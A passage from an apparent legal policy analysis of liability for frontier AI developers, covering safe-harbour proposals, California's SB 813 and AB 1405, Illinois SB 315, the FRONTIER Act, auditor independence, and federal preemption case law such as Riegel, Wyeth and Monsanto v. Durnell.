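- suits against a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent
- suits under statutes, such as consumer protection and civil rights laws
- suits over ordinary business accidents, such as an injury at the developer's offices

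Hugging Face could still sue over the July 2026 breach, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. The trucking company from the earlier example would probably lose. Because a criminal misused the model, the company would have to show gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care, and failing to buy a better monitoring system doesn't sound extreme.

Ball's rule is harder to apply to the suicide cases. Under it, OpenAI could end a suit by arguing that a user had misused ChatGPT, before anyone considered whether the company had been careful, so the parties would argue at length over what counts as misuse.

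If a private regulator was negligent, the commission could revoke its licence, and all of its clients would lose their protection. Ball wants this threat to stop developers from choosing the most lenient regulator. He calls it a "blunt instrument" and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. It may be too blunt even for that, since revoking one regulator's licence could expose three or four large companies to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong.

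Ball also suggested weaker versions of the safe harbour. One would cover only incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that, a rebuttable presumption would apply instead, a conclusion the court must draw unless the other side produces enough evidence against it.

### California's first attempt

California's SB 813 began as a much stronger version of the same bargain. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill, and Senator Jerry McNerney carried it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the text of March 2025, under which the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A defendant that proved it had a certificate in force at the time of an injury would have had an affirmative defence, and would have won even if it had been careless.

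This went further than Ball's proposal. It covered all claims for personal injury and property damage, not only those over misuse, and it protected companies that used a certified model as well as the model's developer. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. In that case, the pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the software's developer.

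Consumer lawyers and technology companies both opposed the bill, for almost opposite reasons. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a developer could already tell a jury it had met a good private standard, so the defence would make a difference mainly when the standard was bad. A coalition of child-safety and technology groups objected that a developer would keep its protection even while the Attorney General was trying to remove its certifier for breaking the rules.

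The California Chamber of Commerce thought the Attorney General lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers and that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague. TechNet, a trade group, wanted more industry involvement and preferred established standards bodies. The committee worried that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards. Fathom had said that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as certifiers.

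McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had used reasonable care. The presumption would not cover companies that only used the model. The committee then approved the bill by 10 votes to 0.

### What the presumption would have done at trial

Under the new rule as it stood in May 2025, a victim could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that "the court finds contrary to the presumption" (Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025).

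If the trucking company sues in California under this text, the developer first has to prove that a designated certifier had certified the model and that the certificate was in force when the worm struck. It doesn't have to prove that the certifier was right. The trucking company could challenge this proof, for example by showing that the developer had changed the model so much that the certificate no longer covered it.

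If the developer proves these facts, the court must presume that it used reasonable care until the trucking company produces evidence that it didn't. An internal email warning that the safeguards were failing would probably be enough, as would expert testimony that a careful developer would have bought the monitoring system. The presumption then disappears, and the jury weighs the certificate along with all the other evidence. If the trucking company has no evidence that could persuade a reasonable juror, the judge ends the case without sending it to the jury.

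The result would be almost the same without the presumption, because the plaintiff in a negligence suit already has to produce evidence of carelessness to reach the jury and then persuade the jury. Presumptions are most powerful when they move a burden from one side to the other, and here the plaintiff already had it. California has a stronger kind of presumption that shifts the burden of proof itself, but that wouldn't have changed much either, for the same reason.

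The rule could still have helped developers before trial. In *Aguilar v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (2001), the Supreme Court of California held that a defendant who wants a judge to end a case early must offer some evidence, not just point out that the plaintiff has none. A certificate alone might have met that requirement. The victim would then have had to produce evidence, most of which is usually in the developer's files.

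The meaning of "the court finds" could also have been disputed. The words might mean only that the judge checks whether the victim's evidence points the other way, but a developer would argue that the judge had to find it convincing, which would give the judge part of the jury's job. California's constitution guarantees juries in civil cases, so a court would probably have preferred the first reading.

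In a design-defect suit, the presumption might have done nothing, because even a careful manufacturer can lose under California's risk-benefit test.

A legislature that wanted a stronger presumption could require clear and convincing evidence to overcome it. Jurors who were 60% sure the developer had been careless would then have to find for the developer.

### What survived

By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption. In the version that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes, a new state commission would designate the certifiers, now called independent verification organizations (IVOs). TechNet still opposed the bill, complaining that the framework "lacks clear incentives". The complaint was fair, because the presumption had been the main incentive.

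By the summer, the commission was also due to write two standards, one for complying with state law and a more demanding one for safety. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records the Chamber of Commerce's objection that seven commissioners couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI. TechNet warned that California, Ohio and Connecticut might adopt conflicting rules. The legislature then dropped the commission and both standards. The Senate approved the final text 37 to 0, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

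The signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no presumption and no safe harbour. Its one sentence about using an audit in court provides that, in a suit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone performed an audit under a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The Assembly committee had added nearly the same sentence in July.

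This rule can help either side. A developer can tell the jury that it paid for an independent audit, and a victim can ask why the developer ignored what the auditor found. Read literally, the rule covers only the fact that an audit took place, not its result, but a court would probably admit both because jurors would learn very little from that fact alone. The rule may not change much, because courts could generally admit this kind of evidence anyway, and California judges can still exclude relevant evidence that is likely to mislead a jury.

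It's also unclear which standards will count. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating IVOs, and it must convene working groups to help identify standards. The law doesn't clearly require the agency to adopt a standard for testing a model.

Nobody has to hire an IVO, and failing to meet a standard doesn't create liability by itself. In 2025, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office promised certified developers "certain legal protections". Its announcement of the signing, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes a voluntary framework and doesn't mention any protections. A developer might still want an audit to reassure customers or to show a jury. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive she saw the law as a first step towards a system with more compulsory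 audits.

### Checking the plan or judging it

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits in California must register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines these audits as checks on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, and AB 1405 presumably uses the same definition. For a frontier developer, the most important such law is SB 53, which requires it to follow its own safety plan, so an audit would mostly check whether it had done so. An IVO also has to show expertise in assessing a model's risks, so a developer could ask it to assess those too.

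Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance with SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor can recommend better ways of complying, but doesn't have to decide whether the developer's plan would keep anyone safe.

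SB 315 also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may be difficult. In a letter about AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards for conducting audits.

The FRONTIER Act would separate auditing a developer's compliance from judging its safeguards. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, large developers would need a yearly compliance audit if they had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Only the very largest developers would also need an IVO's opinion on whether their safeguards were good enough.

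| | Compulsory? | What the auditor judges | Who sees the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Compliance with state law; an IVO can also assess the model's risks | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Compliance with the Act, including the developer's own plan | State officials; the public gets a summary |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Yes, yearly | Compliance with the bill, including the developer's own plan | Federal officials and participating states; the public gets a redacted report |
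| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Yes, continuously | Whether the plan and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough | The Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent |

In a negligence suit, an auditor's opinion that the safeguards were good enough would help the developer much more than an opinion that it had followed its plan. But a finding that the developer broke its own plan would help a victim's lawyer more than a finding that the safeguards were inadequate, because jurors could easily understand it.

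### Who chooses and pays

The developer hires the auditor under all of these laws and bills. SB 813 lets an IVO accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But the company can still consider the result when deciding whether to hire the IVO again the next year. An auditor of frontier developers might have only five possible customers, so losing one could cost it a fifth of its business.

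An early version of AB 1405 would have banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law's ban on seeking or accepting such a job applies only during the audit, so an auditor could apparently join the company as soon as the audit ends.

There is good evidence that who chooses and pays auditors affects what they report. In Gujarat, India, factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 factories. For some of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once,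 and pollution is much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, but auditors of AI models have just as much reason to please their clients.

None of the laws in the table copies this system. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 came closer by suggesting government or pooled funding, so that evaluators wouldn't depend on any one developer. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on how independent the IVOs are.

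### Who answers for a wrong certificate

Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, possibly nobody would have had to pay damages for harm resulting from a wrong certificate. The certificate would have given the developer a defence, and the only penalty for the certifier was losing its designation. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought that the Attorney General might be the only party left who could be sued. A suit against the Attorney General also seems unlikely to succeed, because California law generally protects public bodies from suits over whether to issue a licence or certificate.

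The signed law does not change the developer's liability. It gives auditors no immunity, so victims could try to sue them under ordinary tort law. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman bought shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal of approval, then slipped on a kitchen floor. A California appeal court let her sue the magazine's publisher for carelessly endorsing them. But she had relied on the seal, whereas the trucking company had probably never heard of the model's certificate.

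The auditor would prefer that courts follow *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1992), in which investors lost money on a computer company after its accountants had approved its financial statements. The Supreme Court of California held that an auditor's general duty of care is to its client. Outsiders can sue for careless misstatements only if the auditor meant to influence them. *Bily* was about purely financial losses, so people physically injured by a model might have a stronger claim.

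Aircraft certification shows what can happen when a company's own employees do the regulator's checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees approve much of the company's work on the agency's behalf. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure, according to a congressional investigation. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Over the next two years, two of the planes crashed after software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees could act for it.

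The families mostly sued Boeing. In the suits over the second crash, in Ethiopia, Boeing accepted liability in 2021 and the families agreed not to seek punitive damages, so juries had only to decide how much compensation to award. In November 2025 the first jury to give a verdict awarded one family about $28 million. The first plane had crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and a federal appeals court held in 2024 that the law on deaths at sea gave those families no right to a jury. Boeing could afford to pay, so the families had little need to show that the people who certified the plane were also to blame.

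The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone to several hundred thousand women. It collapsed in 2010 after inspectors discovered the fraud. Because PIP couldn't pay them, some of the women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had certified its quality controls. TÜV had inspected PIP eight times in ten years, always with advance notice.

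A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV for €40,000. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine business records, but had to act if it saw evidence that a product might break the rules. The court left the question of damages to national law, and Germany's highest civil court rejected her claim. In a French case about the same factory, the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

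A certifier's liability may therefore depend heavily on what the law requires it to examine. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs access to a developer's unredacted records at any time, so an IVO that missed a damning test report would have a weaker excuse than TÜV. But a catastrophe that bankrupted a developer would almost certainly bankrupt its auditor too, unless the auditor had enormous insurance coverage.

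Suing the federal government is harder still. In 1973 a fire in a lavatory bin on a Boeing 707 killed more than 120 people near Paris. The airline and the victims' families sued the government for certifying the plane, arguing that the bin didn't meet the fire rules. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected their claims. Congress lets people sue the government for many careless acts, but not for decisions that involve a policy choice. The aviation agency had chosen to spot-check manufacturers' work because it couldn't inspect everything, and the Court held that this choice was protected.

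The protection does not cover violations of a mandatory rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from a vaccine, and his family said regulators had licensed it without receiving required test data. The Court let the suit continue because officials have no choice about whether to follow such a rule.

Under the FRONTIER Act, victims probably couldn't sue the Commerce Department for supervising an IVO too loosely. They might be able to sue if the department had licensed the IVO without obtaining a document its own rules required. They would then have to show that a private company would be liable for a similar mistake under state law. A judge would decide the case alone, because Congress doesn't allow juries in these suits.

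## When official approval limits a jury

A victim who can't recover from the auditor or the government can still sue the developer. The developer will probably reply that federal testers, an auditor or both had examined the model and found nothing wrong. American law can give that approval one of three effects. The jury may hear about the approval and still find the developer liable. A statute may make the approval a defence, so that the developer wins if it did what the statute required. Or federal law may override the state law the victim is suing under, so that the claim doesn't reach a jury.

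Whether approval bars a lawsuit or only serves as evidence matters most when a regulator and a jury answer the same question. In the $400 million example, they disagreed about whether a monitoring system was worth buying. The regulator's answer stands if approval bars the suit, and otherwise the jury's does.

### Approval as evidence

Official approval is normally only evidence that a product is safe. Under section 4 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, jurors may consider a product's compliance with a safety statute or regulation but still find the product defective. Courts treat negligence in much the same way, because they see most safety rules as minimum standards. Boeing had to compensate the families of people killed in 737 MAX crashes even though the plane had a federal certificate.

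In 1969 a four-year-old girl in Minnesota, Lee Ann Gryc, reached across a stove and her cotton pyjamas caught fire. The fabric met the 1953 federal flammability standard, but the jurors also saw a letter in which a company official compared selling such flammable cloth to sitting on a powder keg. They awarded her $750,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages, and the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld both awards in 1980.

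The Restatement's commentary allows a judge to treat compliance with a safety standard as conclusive in unusual cases. The standard should be recent, address the exact design or warning in dispute, and come from a thorough and expert process. A federal test of a model's cyber abilities could be recent and expert, but President Trump's June order sets no pass mark, so a developer has no standard to comply with.

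The EU has a similar rule. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must take safety rules into account, but compliance is a defence only if the law required the feature that made the product defective. A developer that followed the Code of Practice would struggle to use this defence because the Code is voluntary.

### Compliance as a defence

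A legislature can give companies more protection than this. From 1996 until early 2024, a drug company could defeat almost any product liability suit in Michigan if the FDA had approved the drug and its label. The main exceptions were for companies that had misled or bribed the agency.

Texas has a weaker rule. Its courts presume that a manufacturer isn't liable if the product met a mandatory federal standard for the risk that caused the injury. The victim can overcome the presumption by proving that the standard was too weak to protect the public, so the jury may have to judge the regulator's work as well as the manufacturer's. California's SB 813 started with a defence like Michigan's. Amendments reduced it to a presumption weaker than Texas's, then removed the presumption too.

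The main federal proposal of this kind for AI is the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025. It would protect a developer from suits over its AI product's errors when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish information about how it trained and tested the model, and the instructions that govern the model's behaviour. The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limits and failures, and update both the published information and the documentation within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. A developer that was reckless or dishonest would lose the protection.

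Under the bill, nobody has to find the product safe. Suppose an AI system for reading scans misses one tumour in 20, and its developer publishes that figure but doesn't make a cheap fix that would halve the error rate. A patient whose tumour the system missed could sue the doctor for relying on it, but could sue the developer only by showing something like recklessness. The reasoning behind the bill is that a doctor who knows a tool's limits can decide when to trust it. That is fairly persuasive for a published error rate, but less so if the doctor can't tell which scans the system got wrong.

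Jurors could still decide some questions under the RISE Act, such as whether the documentation was clear or when the developer discovered a failure. The Act wouldn't affect the trucking company's case, because the criminal who used the model wasn't a professional serving a client.

### When federal law overrides the suit

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption and distinguish three kinds. In express preemption, Congress writes a clause into the statute that overrides state law. Conflict preemption applies even without such a clause if a company can't obey both laws, or if the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. In field preemption, Congress has taken over a whole subject, so states can't regulate it even with rules that match the federal ones.

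A damages suit can count as state law for this purpose. If a jury finds a company liable for leaving out a precaution, every company in the industry comes under pressure to take it, much as if the state had passed a rule.

#### Medical devices

Federal law on medical devices bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) involved a Florida woman who needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had allowed the pacemaker to be sold because it was substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. The Supreme Court allowed her suit, noting that the agency spent an average of 20 hours on such reviews, which compared a device with older ones without assessing the safety of either.

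Twelve years later, in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the same company relied on the same clause and won. A balloon catheter had burst in a New York man's artery during a heart procedure. This device had gone through full premarket approval, in which the FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application and weighs the device's benefits against its risks. After approval, the manufacturer can't change the design or label in ways that affect safety without the FDA's permission. The Court held eight to one that the clause barred the suit. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop states from running their own approval systems, not to leave injured patients without a remedy.

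In 2005 the FDA approved 32 devices after full review and cleared 3,148 by the lighter route, so about 99% of that year's devices didn't get the protection that Medtronic had in *Riegel*.

#### Drugs

Federal law has no such clause for prescription drugs. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician had lost her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. A Vermont jury awarded her about $7 million after finding that the label should have warned more strongly against that method. The FDA had approved the label, but its rules let the manufacturer strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards. The company could therefore have obeyed both federal and state law, and the Supreme Court let the award stand. The company would have won if it had shown clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

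Mondaq's *Supreme Court Grapples With Roundup® Federal Preemption* contrasts *Wyeth* with later cases that generic drug makers won. Federal law requires these companies to copy the brand-name label, so they could not legally change it themselves.

In *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019), more than 500 people who had taken an osteoporosis drug sued over fractures of the thigh bone. Merck argued that the FDA had already rejected a warning it proposed. An appeals court wanted a jury to decide whether the agency would have refused an adequate warning. The Supreme Court ruled that a judge must decide, because the question depends mainly on the legal effect of the agency's decisions. For this defense to succeed, the manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA told it the warning would not be approved. The judge may have to settle some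 disputed facts, such as what the company told the agency.

#### Nuclear power and airbags

The Supreme Court held in 1983 that the federal government had taken over the whole field of nuclear safety. A year later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, it held by five votes to four that a jury could still award punitive damages against a nuclear company. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a federally licensed plutonium plant in Oklahoma, had been contaminated with plutonium shortly before she died in a car crash, and a jury awarded her estate $10 million in punitive damages. The Court reasoned that federal law didn't bar the award because Congress had assumed, when it legislated on compensation for nuclear accidents, that state damages suits would continue. The odd result is that an Oklahoma jury could punish the plant for lacking a safety measure that the state's legislature couldn't require.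 The case later settled for $1.38 million.

Congress can also write a savings clause, which preserves other laws or suits, but this doesn't always work. After the Transportation Department lost *State Farm*, it wrote a new rule that let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints. Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda that had no driver's airbag, and sued the company. Under the vehicle safety statute's savings clause, complying with a federal standard didn't exempt anyone from common-law liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court nevertheless rejected her suit, five to four. The department had allowed a mixture of restraints so that it could introduce them gradually, and a verdict that every car needed an airbag would have undermined that plan.

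### Monsanto v. Durnell

The newest case is the Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), decided on 25 June. John Durnell developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after using Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label didn't warn about cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer, and had approved the label without a warning. Monsanto's lawyer, Paul Clement, told the justices, "You shouldn't let a single Missouri jury second-guess that judgment" (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability from popular* (2026)).

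Seven of the nine justices agreed with him. The pesticide statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and the parties accepted that a jury's verdict can be a state requirement. Once the EPA approves a label, the manufacturer must use it until the agency approves or orders a change. The approved label is therefore a federal requirement, and a cancer warning would add to it.

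Durnell had argued that Missouri and federal law required the same thing, an adequate warning. The majority thought this far too general because it ignored the EPA's specific decision about cancer. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, replied that approving a label doesn't create a requirement. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) explains her view that approval is only the agency's judgment that the label is adequate, and that this judgment may be wrong or become wrong as evidence accumulates.

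Her view had some support in the record, since a federal appeals court had thrown out the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate in 2022. The majority answered that manufacturers must report new evidence, that anyone can ask the EPA to reconsider, and that a court can review a refusal. These procedures may well improve future labels, but they don't compensate people who are already ill.

The ruling matters a great deal for Monsanto, which had settled more than 100,000 claims for about $11 billion and still faced about 69,000 suits. Dechert, a law firm, expects it also to help makers of products such as cosmetics and over-the-counter drugs, because the statutes covering them have similar clauses. Michael Herz, the law professor who wrote the Regulatory Review essay, warns against drawing larger lessons from a case about one provision. These views are compatible, because *Durnell* does little for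 a company whose statute has no such clause.

Congress has not passed a preemption clause for frontier models, so the ruling doesn't help OpenAI in the current suits. But the ruling means that a single product approval can count as a "requirement". If Congress copied the clause's wording into an AI bill, approval of one model could bar suits across the country, even if nobody in Congress had thought about that model or that risk.

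### Testing, audits and licences for AI

When deciding whether an agency's approval blocks a claim, courts give the most weight to the statute's words. They also consider how thoroughly the agency reviewed safety, whether it examined the risk that caused the harm, and whether the company could have taken the missing precaution without permission. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), peanut farmers complained that a weedkiller had damaged their crops. The EPA's approval of the label didn't block their claims because the agency didn't check whether pesticides worked as advertised.

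**Voluntary federal testing** wouldn't block lawsuits, even if it were thorough. Ten testers working 40 hours a week could spend about 1,700 hours on one model during the June order's 30-day window, more than the FDA's average for a full device review. But the developer doesn't need the testers' approval, and the test imposes no requirement that a jury's verdict could contradict. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Coast Guard had studied propeller guards for boats and decided not to require them. The Supreme Court unanimously let a man sue over his wife's death from an unguarded propeller, because the Coast Guard's decision didn't forbid states to require guards.

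The administration's informal approval of GPT-5.6 in July probably has no more effect. Under *Albrecht*, an agency's action can determine whether federal law overrides a suit only if the agency acted under powers from Congress. Secretary Lutnick did act under a statute when he made his finding about Mythos 5's safeguards, but he was deciding who could have access under export controls, and his decision didn't prevent Anthropic from adding safeguards beyond the ones he had approved.

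**A private audit** doesn't bar a suit either, because an auditor's opinion isn't federal law. This is true even if the government licensed the auditor, unless a statute gives the opinion legal effect. In the trucking company's suit, the jury would hear about the audit and could consider whether the auditor had tested for worms.

**A full licence** could end the suit if Congress wanted it to. Suppose Congress required developers to get a licence and copied the clause from the device statute. If an agency then spent months testing whether a model would write worms, approved a particular set of safeguards and forbade the developer to change them without permission, a claim that those safeguards were too weak at release would almost certainly fail.

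The trucking company's better claim is that the developer should have done more during the four months after release. If the licence let the developer tighten its safeguards without permission, *Wyeth* would help the company, but only if there was no express preemption clause. If there was one, the developer could cite a footnote in *Durnell*, where the Supreme Court reasoned that a cancer warning would have been an additional requirement even if Monsanto had been free to add it. The company might then have to show that the developer had broken a condition of its licence, since *Riegel* did not bar suits that enforce the federal rules themselves.

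The wording would matter even more to parents suing over a chatbot's conversations with their child. An agency that licensed models for catastrophic risk might never have tested those conversations. If the clause covered only the risks the agency had examined, the parents could sue. The device clause covers any requirement that relates to a device's safety, so copying it could block their suit even if no regulator had considered the danger.

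### What the bills would do

None of the main federal proposals clearly gives developers immunity from damages suits, but the wording isn't equally safe for victims.

| Proposal | State rules it would override | What it preserves | Would suits against developers survive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | "New substantive obligations" on developers about disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | "Generally applicable laws" that "do not target artificial intelligence developers" | Probably |
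| Great American AI Act, June draft | Rules on developing frontier models, for three years | "Consumer protection and generally applicable laws", in the American Action Forum's summary | Probably |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | State common law, according to the company | Probably, but the company is rewriting the clause |
| Senate draft, September | State AI laws | Not public | Unknown |

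#### The FRONTIER Act

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives text overrides any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" in the listed areas. It doesn't mention negligence or damages, but a developer could point out that the Supreme Court has long read "requirement" to include duties under tort law. A suit claiming that the developer should have warned the public about a model's cyber abilities would look a lot like a disclosure requirement about catastrophic risk.

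The victim would answer that negligence law is generally applicable and doesn't target AI developers, so the savings clause preserves it. This is the more natural reading. (The patient in *Riegel* also argued that general duties were exempt, and lost, but he was relying on an unclear FDA regulation and not on the statute's own words.)

The savings clause is also weak because it begins with "Nothing in this section", so it limits section 9 but doesn't rule out a conflict with the rest of the bill. A developer whose safeguards had satisfied a licensed auditor might argue, as Honda did, that a verdict against it would upset a balance struck by federal law. That argument is weaker than Honda's, because the balance would have been struck by a private auditor rather than chosen by an agency as national policy. Congress could remove most of the doubt by adding a sentence that preserves common-law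 damages suits and rules out implied preemption.

Trahan's planned revision would leave stricter state laws in force, so it would probably help victims too. A verdict that requires more care than the federal rules do would seem to count as stricter state law, though a court would have to decide that from the final text.

The July text is much more explicit about auditors. A licensed IVO would be "immune from suit and liability" for losses from a catastrophic risk posed by a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that acted consistently with its duties and the regulations couldn't be guilty of willful misconduct.

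Suppose an IVO deliberately ignores evidence that a model will write a worm, and the worm then does $2 billion of damage to hospital computers without injuring anyone. The hospitals couldn't recover anything from the IVO. But if a different worm harmed only the trucking company, and never posed a risk of a larger loss, the company could still try to sue the IVO for its $30 million. The immunity is therefore broadest for the disasters that IVOs are supposed to prevent. The immunity does help people suing developers, because a court would notice that the drafters could have protected developers too but gave immunity only to auditors.

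#### The other drafts

American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists product liability among the subjects that the act, the FRONTIER Act's longer forerunner, would leave to the states. Others doubted that courts would read the limits so generously. In a June letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that the technology industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

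Anthropic's draft would override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and critical incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, a list that closely matches the FRONTIER Act's. Cimino's assurance that the draft preserves common law is helpful, but a judge would apply the words Congress enacted, not a company's description of an earlier draft. Anthropic said in June that it wanted preemption to be "surgical", as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported. Naming damages suits in the savings clause would be an easy way to show this.

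The Senate draft could have the largest effect. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the draft would impose a federal duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Whether that duty would help victims depends on who can enforce it. If it replaced state negligence law and only the government could sue over a breach, the trucking company would lose its negligence claim and have no federal claim to replace it.

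Agencies have also tried to override state law without waiting for Congress. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide that question for itself. The proposal targeted state AI statutes, and extending it to ordinary negligence suits would require a much bolder legal theory.

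### The case against a safe harbour

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that complying with federal rules should not give developers "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability". ARI also wants Congress to rule out implied preemption of state law, which would prevent a repeat of *Geier*.

ARI mainly complains that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. It also claims that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years. If compliance means following a plan that the developer wrote and can rewrite, a safe harbour would let the developer set the limits of its own liability. This is a strong objection to protecting a company for complying with a law like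 SB 53.

This argument is less convincing against a strict licence. If a competent agency had tested the safeguard in dispute and approved it on good evidence, a jury that rejected it would be second-guessing people who probably knew more. ARI would keep damages suits even then. Probably the best reason to keep them is that an approval can quickly become outdated as criminals find new tricks and developers change their models.

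Congress could treat state AI statutes and damages suits differently. Ball, who proposed the safe harbour for certified developers, also drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which would create a three-year "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of AI regulations. But one of its stated purposes is to "reinforce the common law". Some Democrats want to go further in the victims' favour. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

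Congress could also write a much narrower defence that covers only the risks an agency had tested and ends as soon as the developer learns something that casts doubt on the result. The trucking company would then lose its claim about the safeguards at release, but it could still ask a jury to decide what the developer learned in the next four months and how it responded.

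## Suing for negligence or a defective product

No federal approval currently bars a damages suit over a frontier model, so the trucking company whose records the worm wiped can sue the developer. To win a negligence claim, it must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the loss, and that the law compensates this kind of loss. The judge decides some of these questions and the jury decides the rest.

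| Question | Who normally decides |
| --- | --- |
| Did the developer owe the victim a duty of care? | Judge |
| Did the developer fail to take reasonable care? | Jury |
| Would the loss have happened anyway? | Jury |
| Was the loss foreseeable, including any misuse by someone else? | Jury, unless only one answer is reasonable |
| Does the law compensate this kind of loss? | Judge |
| How much money should the victim get? | Jury |
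| Which experts may testify? | Judge |
| Is the model a product? | Usually the judge |

### Duty

The general duty of care covers harm from a company's own conduct, but it doesn't usually require anyone to protect strangers from another person's crimes. OpenAI is relying on this limit in the suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

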